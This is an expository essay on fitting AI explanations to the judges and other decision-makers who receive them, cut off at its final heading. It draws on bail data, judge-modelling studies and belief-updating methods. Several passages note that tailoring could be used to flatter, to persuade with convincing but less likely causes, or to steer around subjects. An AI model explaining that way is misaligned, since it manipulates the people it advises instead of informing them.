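# Fitting AI explanations to the person who must decide

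## What an explanation to a decision-maker contains and why the recipient matters

Courts, hospitals and banks use AI systems to advise the people who make decisions. The system recommends an action, such as releasing a defendant, ordering a scan or refusing a loan, and may also give an explanation, in the everyday sense of an answer to the question "why?". Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how to produce such answers, have mostly asked what in the system's computation led to its output. One can also ask what the recipient, the person who receives the explanation and makes the decision, has to learn in order to decide well. Changing an explanation's content to fit an estimate of the recipient is called tailoring. Tailoring can help the recipient decide or merely win their agreement, and it is hard for an observer to tell which has happened.

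Bail decisions show the problem well. A man is charged with burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. An AI system trained on past cases recommends release. Suppose two judges receive this recommendation for the same case and ask why. One, the cautious judge, considers harm after release, such as a new offence, far worse than needless detention. The other, the circumstance-minded judge, gives weight to the defendant's job, housing, health and family. Both judges are invented, but past rulings show that real judges differ in how readily they release defendants.

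Caution here describes how a judge weighs the risk of releasing someone who goes on to do harm against the risk of jailing someone who would have done none. It is not a political label. A conservative judge may release defendants readily because they distrust the state's power to jail people who haven't been convicted, and a liberal judge may detain readily when the charge is domestic violence. A judge can also have both dispositions, fearing a new offence above all but still wanting to know whether the defendant has a home to go to.

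### Feature attribution and faithfulness

Many current systems explain a prediction with a feature attribution, a list that scores how much each input pushed the model towards that prediction. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the most popular way to explain a single prediction. Two common algorithms for it are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how far each moves the prediction. Its scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

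Suppose the system puts the defendant's chance of missing court or offending again at 18 per cent, against 30 per cent for the average defendant. A SHAP-style list might read: no missed court dates, minus 9 percentage points; age 44, minus 6; an earlier arrest, plus 5; a steady job, minus 2. These add up to minus 12, the full difference between the defendant's risk and the average.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the AI's output. If the model had relied on the man's postcode, a list that credited his age would be unfaithful, however sensible it looked. Chen, Feng and colleagues note in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) that LIME and SHAP both compute their scores from a simpler local stand-in for the model. The faithfulness of the scores therefore depends on how closely the stand-in matches the model. A justification, by contrast, gives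 reasons why a decision is good, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. The fact that the man has lived with his sister for ten years may be an excellent reason to release him, even if the model never had that information.

Even a faithful list may help neither judge. The cautious judge is worried about a serious new offence, but the list explains a combined risk in which a missed hearing counts the same as an assault. It includes the earlier arrest but not what the arrest was for. The circumstance-minded judge finds the job at the bottom and nothing about housing, health or family, and cannot tell whether the model lacked those facts or had them and gave them no weight. A feature attribution ranks inputs by how much they affect the model's output, but a judge needs reasons ranked by their bearing on the decision, and there is no general reason for the two rankings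 to agree.

### How people explain things to one another

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. In the work he reviewed, human explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which is called the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" That she was hot is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat explains both equally well. The same can happen in court. A clean record of appearances helps to explain why the system recommends release rather than detention,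 but it does little for a judge who wonders why the system recommends plain release rather than release with an electronic tag, because the record supports both.

Contrast also makes explaining easier. To say why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, one need only mention eight legs instead of six and can leave out the eyes and wings. A person who states a foil also shows the explainer what puzzles them. But people often leave the foil unsaid, so the system has to ask for it or infer it. Miller notes that taking "why release?" to mean "why release rather than not release?" does not help, since a full answer would have to list every cause. Some philosophers also deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people ask plain questions of fact out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. This objection matters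 less for advice to a judge, because a judge who stops to ask why has usually expected something else.

People select one or two causes out of a very large number when they explain something, and they do so with certain biases. They also find a cause more satisfying than a statistic. "Most defendants like him return to court" explains little until someone adds why such defendants return. This finding concerns what people accept as an explanation, so a judge weighing risks may still need the statistic.

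Finally, explanations are social. One person transfers knowledge to another and shapes it according to what they think the other already believes. Miller's three properties are still used well outside the courts. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) restates them as questions about what to contrast, which causes to put first and how to shape an explanation for its recipient.

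In the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory, as Lai and colleagues describe it, an explainer first gathers all the reasons that could explain something, then communicates them with attention to the impression they make. Lai and colleagues argue that explainable AI has dealt almost only with gathering reasons. Miller similarly objects that extracting a causal chain and displaying it to someone is causal attribution, and not necessarily explanation.

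Communicating an explanation carries a risk of misleading the recipient, because people explain partly to influence what others believe and do. Miller allows that a system built to gain trust might do better by giving a convincing but less likely explanation than by giving the true cause. A judge who has to answer for the ruling has strong reason to want the true cause, even if it is less convincing.

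### What a system would have to know about the judge

If an explainer shapes an explanation by beliefs about the other person, an AI system needs a model of the recipient, which is an estimate of the person's priorities, knowledge and expected answer. Priorities are how much weight the person gives to each consideration or type of error, and they distinguish the cautious judge from the circumstance-minded one. Knowledge covers what the person knows, is mistaken about or has not used. Either judge might have missed, for instance, that the earlier arrest ended without a charge. The expected answer is what the person thought the system would recommend, and it is usually the foil.

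An explainer who guesses the wrong foil gives a correct but useless answer. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, whom a prison priest asked why he robbed banks. "That's where the money is," said Sutton. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than anything else. Expectations also affect whether to explain at all, since people often need no explanation until something surprises them, as Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) observe in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, accordingly ask for estimates of both the person's own task and goals and what the person takes the AI's to be.

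Tailoring changes the explanation but not the recommendation, so both judges are given the recommendation "release". For the cautious judge, the system might begin with what the earlier arrest was for and how long ago it happened. For the judge who focuses on circumstances, it might begin with the steady job. Tailoring is limited because the explanation must still reflect how the system reached its prediction. The job moved the prediction by two points, so an explanation that begins with it must not leave the judge thinking it was the main reason for the recommendation.

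A system that advised one judge to detain and the other to release, on the same file, would be fitting its recommendation to the judge rather than its explanation. This can be argued for, since people who weigh errors differently may rightly prefer different decisions. But changing how the reasons for release are presented cannot settle what the system should recommend, and an honest explanation may still leave the cautious judge with good grounds to detain.

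Researchers were fitting explanations to users before today's machine-learning models existed. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could cite the rules behind its advice on treating infections, but it gave everyone the same explanation. GUIDON, a teaching program built on MYCIN's knowledge, sorted its students into four levels from beginner to expert. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982), Wallis and Shortliffe described a prototype that scored each medical concept for complexity and let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. It skipped steps that were too simple or too complex for the user, unless they involved a sufficiently important concept. When asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, it gave a user at level 3 a single intermediate step, high blood calcium, and offered more detail on request. Three years later, *Tailoring Explanations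 for the User* presented a method for inferring the user's goal from a conversation and choosing the explanation's point of view to suit that goal. Kass and Finin then made the general point that designers can build one set of assumptions into the system if all users are alike, but good explanations require an explicit model of each user if users differ in knowledge or goals. Yet in 2021 Mueller and colleagues found that most proposed systems still offered everyone the same explanation.

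Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) later made a broader version of this demand in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, where they ask what would make an AI system a partner in thought rather than a tool. One of their requirements is "You understand me": the system should use what it has observed of a person to understand their goals, plans, limits and possibly false beliefs. The person must also be able to understand the system, and both must work from a shared and accurate picture of the world. Accuracy matters for tailoring because a system that understood the decision-maker but was not required to be accurate could easily flatter them. Collins and colleagues want engineers to build the model of the person explicitly, using methods from cognitive science, rather than hope that it emerges from training on more data. Their paper is a proposal, so evidence for it has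 to come from other work.

### What the recipient brings

A mathematical argument by Chen and colleagues implies that, without some assumption about the recipient, we have no reason to expect an explanation to improve a decision.

Let X be the case file. The function f(X) gives the true answer, for instance whether this defendant would offend again, and g(X) gives the model's prediction. A third function, z(X), equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The recipient has their own approximation of each function and starts with a set of intuitions, H, such as the belief that older people reoffend less. The explanation, E, comes from g alone, as with LIME and SHAP.

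Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation can help a recipient with no relevant intuitions guess the model's prediction when the system hides it. They also prove that when the system shows the prediction, the explanation cannot further improve this recipient's understanding of the true answer or of where the model errs. The proof relies on the explanation carrying no information about the true answer or the model's errors beyond what the file and the model already provide. It also assumes that the model's prediction is the best it can make from the file, which leaves nothing useful for the explanation to add. Therefore, in tasks where people do not already know the answer, a person and an AI together cannot be expected to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone unless one assumes something about the person's intuitions.

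They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles without knowing any human language. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model links this string to sport, but not whether the model is right to do so. A judge, however, can object that race should play no part in a prediction, or that more schooling should not have raised a defendant's risk score. In both cases the explanation helps by prompting the judge to use knowledge they already had, so it helps only as far as that knowledge is sound. The same explanation can therefore affect people differently. The two points for a steady job may suggest to the circumstance-minded judge that the model undervalues work, but have no effect on the cautious judge.

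To test the role of intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles containing only age and education, with a prediction and a highlighted feature that the researchers had made up. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", which left them little prior knowledge to draw on. This group agreed with the AI 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the real names.

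The more informative comparison holds the prediction fixed. Among participants who believed that education and age both raise income and that education matters more, agreement was 90.7 per cent when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.6 per cent when it contradicted them. Only the explanation differed, so it accounts for the seven-point gap. But the study measured agreement, not accuracy, and the researchers present it as support for their framework, not as a test of the theorems. It shows that people are more likely to agree with the same prediction when the explanation matches their beliefs, which a system could exploit as easily as it could use it to help them.

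Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which intuitions an explanation relies on, and measure them. In their own study, they did this with two questions, one on which feature matters more and one on whether the effect is positive. Only 70 of the 136 participants who saw the real feature names held the beliefs the researchers had expected, even though the topic was as familiar as how schooling and age relate to pay.

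## What past rulings reveal about a judge's priorities

A system that tailors its explanations to a judge can use the judge's past rulings as evidence of what they give weight to, instead of assuming it. If a judge has ruled on a thousand bail cases, court records contain a thousand examples of whom they did and didn't release.

An algorithm can search those examples for a rule that reproduces the judge's decisions from the recorded facts of each case, such as the charge, the defendant's age and the number of earlier warrants. The rule predicts how the judge would decide a new case, whether or not that decision would be wise, because it is learned from the judge's past decisions. A risk tool, by contrast, is learned from what defendants did after release. One can also inspect the rule to see which facts it uses.

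### Small decision trees for 21 magistrates

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted such models to bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 court-approved settlement, the county promptly releases most people arrested for misdemeanours. Others, including those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while already on release, go before a magistrate. The magistrate grants either a personal bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing up front, or a secured bond, which the defendant must pay for before leaving jail. A defendant who can pay goes home either way, so the choice is not quite between release and detention.

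From 531,921 case records, the researchers kept 22,361 cases heard by 21 magistrates. They excluded, among others, cases in which a magistrate approved release without a hearing, because those decisions partly reflect the views of the staff who screen defendants. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the remaining cases.

The researchers described each magistrate with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. In a made-up example, the first question might be whether a court has revoked the defendant's bond before. If so, the tree predicts a secured bond. If not, the next question is whether the defendant is over 30, and so on until the tree gives a prediction. The real trees use at most five questions for any one case. The fitting procedure also adds a penalty for every end point, so an extra branch is kept only if it cuts the error rate by at least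 half a percentage point.

Analysts usually keep only the best-scoring tree, but Manchanda and colleagues kept every tree that scored within 1 per cent of the best, a collection they call a Rashomon set. The sets ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another. In the set for the magistrate labelled Judge 17, one tree uses the defendant's age. Another leaves out age and uses whether the defendant has a medical condition, yet it reproduces the rulings about equally well. A system that kept only one of these trees might choose its reasons as if Judge 17 were wary of young defendants, or as if Judge 17 made allowances for illness, although the rulings support both readings.

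### The cases that no tree explains

For each magistrate, the researchers then picked out the cases that every tree in the set got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up about 18 per cent of all cases, ranging from 2 to 33 per cent across individual magistrates. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for every one. Some forms contained mistakes; on one, the magistrate had ticked boxes for two kinds of bond. Some defendants had a history in other counties that the Harris County data lacked. In the remaining cases, the magistrate had relied on details from the hearing that the database did not record.

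Some bond decisions depended on details of the individual case. One magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and who knew when he was next due to appear. Two other defendants faced the same grade of family assault charge, but only one received a personal bond, because the violence in the other case was worse. The database recorded the missed hearing and the charges, but not the man's explanation or the severity of the violence.

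Gaps in the data matter most for a judge who focuses on defendants' circumstances. The data include a few circumstances, such as homelessness, but not whether a relative can take the defendant in. If a judge regularly asks about this and acts on the answer, the judge's rulings will look erratic, and a model fitted to them will understate how much the judge cares about housing. A cautious judge, who looks mainly at charges and criminal history, is much easier to model because courts record those things.

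Manchanda and colleagues treat the unexplainable cases as noise and leave them out of the next step. All 100 had a reason, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers report no similar reading of cases that the trees predicted correctly. Magistrates' notes may well mention unrecorded details in those cases too.

After removing the unexplainable cases, the researchers fitted one tree per magistrate to the rest. These trees matched between 75 and 100 per cent of each magistrate's remaining rulings, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Some of this accuracy comes from the removal itself, which discarded the cases that every good tree gets wrong. For Judge 4, the best tree matched 66 per cent of all rulings, while the new tree matched 92 per cent of those that remained.

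The researchers also report accuracy only on the cases they used to fit the trees. This doesn't show how well the trees predict new cases, which a system advising a judge would have to do. They acknowledge that the tree for Judge 2 is overfitted, meaning it fits accidents of the data. Some of its predictions rest on fewer than 20 cases, and it still gets 23 per cent of the rulings wrong.

Someone who always predicted a secured bond would be right in 82.5 per cent of the original cases. The researchers therefore gave both outcomes equal weight when fitting the trees, and they report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two kinds of bond. A constant guess scores 50 per cent on this measure and Judge 4's tree scores 93, so the tree reflects something more specific than general severity.

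### How much judges differ

Manchanda and colleagues compared what the magistrates attend to by fitting larger models and measuring how much each model depended on each fact. Age was among the 15 most important facts for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was for 19. The lists otherwise differed. For example, whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 for 12 magistrates.

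Such rankings are only indirect evidence of what a judge cares about. For one magistrate, homelessness ranked third when the researchers shuffled that column's values among the cases and measured the loss of accuracy. It ranked only 33rd when they deleted the column and refitted the model, presumably because other facts, such as a missing address, could stand in for it. The model may predict rulings about as accurately without the homelessness column, even if homelessness is what moved the magistrate.

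The researchers then checked whether magistrates decided similar cases alike. They took a case, found a close match decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a different one, and repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. The decisions matched 76 per cent of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases and about 55 per cent of the time when different magistrates did, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

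When 82.5 per cent of cases have the same outcome, two cases picked at random will end alike about 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71), so the rates should be compared with 71 per cent rather than 50. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is better evidence that the magistrate matters, because both comparisons used the same starting cases. But part of that gap may come from differences in the cases each magistrate heard. An algorithm that saw only the case facts could name the magistrate 12.7 per cent of the time, against 4.8 per cent by chance, so the magistrates did not all hear quite the same mix.

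Some disagreements followed simple patterns. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave different predictions in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. This suggests that a system may need to discuss a defendant's youth more with one of these judges than with the other.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested judge-specific models more strictly, on rulings they had not seen. The data were 18,937 decisions by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges who had more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by the other judges. The inputs included what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Zambrano averaged each model's scores over the three outcomes, so that shared arrangements, which were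 rare, counted as much as the other two outcomes.

With one learning algorithm, the judge-specific model beat the general model on its own judge's cases for all 13 judges, and with each of two other algorithms it did so for 9 of the 13. This is a real advantage, given that the judge-specific models had only a few hundred rulings to learn from. They also transferred poorly to other judges' cases. One judge's model scored 83.5 on that judge's cases and 66.9 on another's.

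The advantage for any single judge is less certain. The highest score, 92.85, rests on 63 test rulings. When Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data and ran the same algorithm again, that judge's model fell to 86.5, below the general model's 88.6 on the same cases. The inputs are also open to question, because a language model extracted them from the text of the rulings. One input is whether each parent is fit to raise the child, and a judge who has already chosen the mother may describe the father accordingly. In that case the model is partly predicting the judge's decision from the judge's own conclusions. (Zambrano replaced the judges' names because French law forbids using them to predict how a judge will rule; whether courts should allow such models at all is a separate question.)

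### Why a ruling does not reveal a priority

Even a model that predicts a judge's rulings perfectly may not show what the judge cares about, because a ruling also depends on what the judge believes about the defendant.

Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will do harm if released. Let H be how bad the judge considers that harm, and N how bad they consider needless detention. Release carries an expected cost of p × H, and detention carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. The judge detains when the first is larger, which happens when

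p > N / (N + H).

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold, which reflects their priorities. A cautious judge who considers harm after release nine times worse than needless detention has a threshold of 10 per cent. A judge who considers such harm three times worse has a threshold of 25 per cent.

Suppose a judge detains the man charged with burglary, whose risk the system put at 18 per cent. The judge may accept that figure and have a threshold of 10 per cent. Or the judge may have a threshold of 25 per cent but put the risk at 35, either because the earlier arrest seems to be the sign of a habit or because the judge heard in court that the man had threatened the householder. The court's data would show the same facts and the same decision in all three cases.

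A judge who estimates every risk at twice its true level and detains above 40 per cent makes the same decisions as one who estimates risks correctly and detains above 20 per cent, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting more rulings of the same kind. Similarly, if one of the Harris County trees predicts secured bonds for young defendants, the magistrate may think the young are riskier, may worry less about jailing them, or may be responding to something else that young defendants have in common.

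The right explanation depends on which account is true. If the judge fears harm more, there is no mistake to correct. The system can separate the risk of a missed hearing from the risk of violence, since the judge may care about only one of them, but the judge may still decide to detain. If the judge has overestimated the risk, the explanation should begin with the fact that the earlier arrest ended without a charge, then give the rate at which defendants with similar records offend again. If the judge knows about a threat that the system does not have on record, using the 18 per cent figure to argue for release would make the decision worse. The explanation should instead list the facts the system used, so that the judge can see that the threat was not among them.

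The circumstance-minded judge poses another difficulty, because a circumstance can affect either side of the formula. The judge may see a steady job as a sign that the man will turn up for trial, which lowers p, or may worry that he would lose the job if jailed, which raises N. If losing the job makes needless detention twice as bad, the cautious judge's threshold rises from 10 per cent to 2/11, or just over 18 per cent, and that judge would narrowly release him. A judge concerned about whether the man will turn up needs to hear that the job lowered the predicted risk by two percentage points, while a judge concerned about the harm of jail needs to know what he stands to lose, which no risk prediction includes.

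Judges' accounts suggest that even this formula is incomplete. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that use a pretrial risk tool. The judges described a tension between the tool's score and their efforts to learn about defendants' lives. They also said they looked at criminal background and earlier violence to assess how blameworthy a defendant was. Blame is different from risk, but a model fitted to rulings would use the same criminal record to represent both.

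### What overrides add

When a judge overrides a recommendation, the record includes both the system's estimate and the judge's decision. If it also includes what released defendants went on to do, researchers can begin to separate the judge's priorities from other reasons for the override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) takes this approach with 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

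The method compares the judge and the system at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimate what would have happened if the system had also released 80 per cent, starting with those it rated safest. If the judge differs from the system only in priorities, both rank defendants in the same order, so both release the same people and the same share of them miss court or face a new arrest (the misconduct rate). If the misconduct rates differ, the judge must be ranking defendants differently, because of mistaken beliefs or because of information the system lacks.

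The comparison requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observes. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases, which gave the judges similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants. They repeated the exercise for defendants below various risk scores to estimate the system's misconduct rate at each level of release.

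About 90 per cent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the system would have had at their own release rate. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random. The other 10 per cent or so did better than the system. Release rates also varied, from just over 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent, so the judges probably had different thresholds. But priorities alone cannot explain the results, because a judge who differed from the system only in threshold would have had the same misconduct rate as the system at the same release rate.

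This conclusion assumes that all the judges were trying to prevent the same things and that each applied one threshold to everybody. A cautious judge might accept missed hearings to prevent violence, and would then look unskilled on a measure that counts both. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the system.

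It is harder to rule out that some judges accept more risk because of a defendant's circumstances, such as having a job, and so release some riskier defendants on purpose. The law in that city allows judges to consider only risk, but some may consider other things anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the system. They did not group defendants by employment, housing or family.

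The study also examined rulings that a model cannot predict. The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group, and trained a model for each group to predict its rulings from the facts available to the system. The two groups used those facts in much the same way. But the stronger judges' actual rulings led to less misconduct than the predicted ones would have, which suggests that these judges departed from their usual pattern when they knew something useful. The weaker judges' actual rulings led to more misconduct than their predicted ones would have.

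An unpredictable ruling can reflect knowledge in one judge and error in another. Manchanda and colleagues found a reason behind every unexplainable case they read, but they couldn't tell whether the reasons were good because they had no data on what the defendants did next. In the overrides study, the weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones were more likely to consider mental health, addiction and money when setting cash bail, and less likely to consider race. This small survey offers tentative evidence that attention to circumstances can make a judge more accurate.

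Apparent caution can also be temporary. After handling the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no detectable change. Across all the judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. A model fitted to rulings from those few days would have made the weaker judges look more cautious than they usually were.

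The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, which is the main limitation for tailoring explanations. Angelova and colleagues can say with some confidence that most of the 62 judges ranked defendants worse than the system did, but they usually can't say how well a particular judge performs, so a system advising one judge needs other evidence.

The most direct evidence would be the judge's own estimate of the risk, given before they see the recommendation. With estimates from many cases, researchers could find the threshold at which the judge switches from release to detention. They could also compare the estimates with what released defendants did to see whether the judge tends to overestimate risk. But they would have to ask the judge for these estimates, and a judge who has already made up their mind may choose a number to match.

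Researchers need a different check for unrecorded knowledge. They could give several judges the same written file, so that none knew anything the others did not. Zambrano reports that recruiting judges for such a test has proved impractical, partly because they take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. A court could more easily ask judges who override a recommendation to write down any fact they relied on that was not in the file. In the burglary case, a judge who puts the risk at 18 per cent, as the system does, and still detains the man is acting on priorities. A judge who puts it at 35 per cent and cites only the earlier arrest has probably misjudged that arrest. If the judge's stated reason for the 35 per cent is that the man threatened the householder, the system's figure is probably too low.

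## Finding out what a recipient knows and wants explained

Past rulings alone cannot show why a judge detained someone, but a conversation often can, because people who object to a recommendation tend to say why. If the cautious judge responds to a recommendation of release with "but he has been arrested before", the system can discuss that arrest first. The objection also suggests that the judge may not know how the arrest ended.

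The recipient pays for this evidence. Questions take up their time, and inferences that need no questions take some of their privacy.

### What it costs to find out

The simplest method is to ask the recipient. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that has put a birthday cake on the patio because it doesn't fit in the fridge. When the owner asks why the cake is there, the robot could answer that it has to stay cool. But the owner already knows that and wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge. The robot can ask where the owner expected the cake to be, or try to guess.

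In court, the matching question is "What did you expect the system to recommend?" The judge's answer identifies the foil and takes a few seconds. But a judge with a full list of hearings would have to answer many times a day, and one who has just said "detention" may feel bound to defend that answer.

The system can also explain first and let the recipient report where the explanation fails. *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation* (Luo, Studer and Dastani) treats an explanation as a tree that leads from facts through intermediate conclusions to a claim. An explanation for releasing the man might start from the facts that he has never missed a court date and that his earlier arrest ended without a charge. These lead to the intermediate conclusion "his risk is low", which leads to the claim "release him". The recipient marks each fact 1 if they can justify it and 0 if they can't, and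 marks each conclusion by whether they understand the reasoning up to that point.

If the judge accepts both facts but marks "his risk is low" with 0, the marks show that the judge doesn't see how the conclusion follows. If the judge also rejects one of the facts, the marks don't show whether the step is a problem too. For its next explanation, the system rules out any that contain something it has established the recipient cannot justify. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest parts that the recipient may or may not be able to justify, and it breaks ties in favour of fewer steps. Luo and colleagues prove that the recipient will end the conversation able to justify the claim, provided that the system has at least one explanation this recipient can understand.

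The proof assumes truthful reports, and a judge may be reluctant to admit in open court that they did not follow a step. It also assumes that a recipient who follows every step will agree, but the cautious judge may still disagree. The method therefore suits claims of fact better than verdicts. Marking every part of an explanation is much more work than answering one question.

A yes-or-no rating takes people less effort to give. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city, with advice from an AI system that was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Each piece of advice came with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree to explain it. After every junction, participants said whether they wanted more explanations of that kind.

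On average, people preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them, but an individual's favourite was not always the kind that helped them most. A system that balanced each person's ratings against their performance led to fewer mistakes than one that followed the ratings alone. The task was easier than judging real advice, because the researchers planted clues in the bad explanations, such as any mention of the weather, and trained participants to spot them. Participants also soon found out when they had taken a wrong turn. A judge who jails a man never learns whether he would have offended if released, so a court could collect judges' ratings of explanations but would have little data on their performance to correct those ratings.

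Some systems estimate what a person knows without asking them. In *ExPerT* (2026), a language model estimates a person's expertise from the wording of their questions, then adjusts the estimate based on how much they hesitated and corrected themselves while typing technical terms. This takes none of the person's time, but they may not know it is happening. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a language model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. They assessed inferences by their content and by how the system produced, stored and shared them. A judge has more at stake than most users, because lawyers on both sides would want a record of which arguments persuade that judge.

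### Updating a model of the judge from an argument

A system that takes objections needs a rule for turning them into a model of the recipient. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) proposes one called Persona. It lists the combinations of beliefs that a person might hold about the questions at issue and gives each combination a probability. Every argument in the conversation then changes these probabilities.

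Suppose the burglary case raises two questions, whether the earlier arrest counts against the man and whether he has a stable home. The judge could hold any of four combinations of beliefs, and the system starts by assigning each a probability of 25 per cent. The system then shows the judge an argument that the arrest should not count because it ended without a charge. The judge rates their confidence in this argument at 0.7.

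People use such scales differently, so Persona first converts the rating into a probability, using two numbers that are specific to the person. The first, s, is the rating they give when they are undecided. The second, r, reflects how much their ratings understate their leanings, with 1 meaning not at all. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. For a rating c above s, the probability is

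p = 1/2 + 1/2 × ((c − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r),

and for a rating at or below s, it is

p = 1/2 − 1/2 × ((s − c) / s)^(1/r).

If this judge has s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, a rating of 0.7 becomes a probability of about 0.77. The system now gives 77 per cent to the two combinations that agree with the argument and 23 per cent to the two that disagree. Within each pair, the proportions stay as they were. In symbols, a combination m that agrees with the argument gets

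new P(m) = p × P(m) / (total P of all combinations that agree).

For a combination that disagrees, 1 − p replaces p, and the total covers the combinations that disagree.

The judge replies, with a confidence of 0.9, that the man has nowhere stable to live and will miss court. That confidence converts to 0.93, and the system applies the same rule again. With these invented numbers, the probabilities (in per cent) change as follows.

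| What the judge may believe | At the start | After the system's argument | After the judge's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest does not count; stable home | 25 | 38.6 | 5.3 |
| Arrest does not count; no stable home | 25 | 38.6 | 71.8 |
| Arrest counts; stable home | 25 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Arrest counts; no stable home | 25 | 11.4 | 21.3 |

The system should now move from the arguments about the arrest to housing. The judge needs to know if a record shows that the man has lived with his sister for ten years, and if housing played no part in the risk figure.

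The personal numbers can change the result completely. A judge with s = 0.7 gives a rating of 0.7 when undecided, so the system's first argument would have left all four combinations at 25 per cent. Under the rule, each new rating also replaces the system's previous estimate for that argument. This suits people who change their minds, but it gives a careless rating as much weight as a considered one.

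To test Persona, Tang and colleagues had 184 people discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, the assistant made an argument. Participants rated their confidence in it, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four overall views of the venue. For each person, the researchers tried 72 pairs of values for s and r, kept the pair that best reproduced the person's rankings so far, and used it to predict a later ranking.

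Values learned from three rounds predicted the fourth round better than values learned from one or two. In rounds two to four, but not in round five, Persona also did better than two simpler versions of itself, one that used the same s and r for everybody and one that took ratings at face value. It generally did better than two older methods by Hunter too.

A second test measured how well each method ranked the arguments by how strongly a person believed them. Persona did no better than the version that took ratings at face value (p = .569), and the version with shared values did worse than both. In this test, converting everyone's ratings in the same way made the rankings worse, and using personal values only made up for that loss.

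The study measured how well Persona predicts people's views, not whether a better model of a person leads to a better explanation or decision. Participants also supplied a rating, a choice and a ranking in every round, which is far more than a judge would tolerate. They picked ready-made counterarguments, whereas a judge speaks freely, and the researchers leave translating ordinary language into logic to later work.

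*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which kept a person's trust in the AI's arguments separate from their certainty about their own. Persona converts both in the same way, so a judge who doubts an argument only because a machine produced it would look like one who disagrees with its content.

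The researchers also plan to use such models to generate more persuasive arguments. A system can use the table above to find which objection it should answer, but the table would be just as useful for finding a subject to avoid.

### Remembering what the recipient already knows

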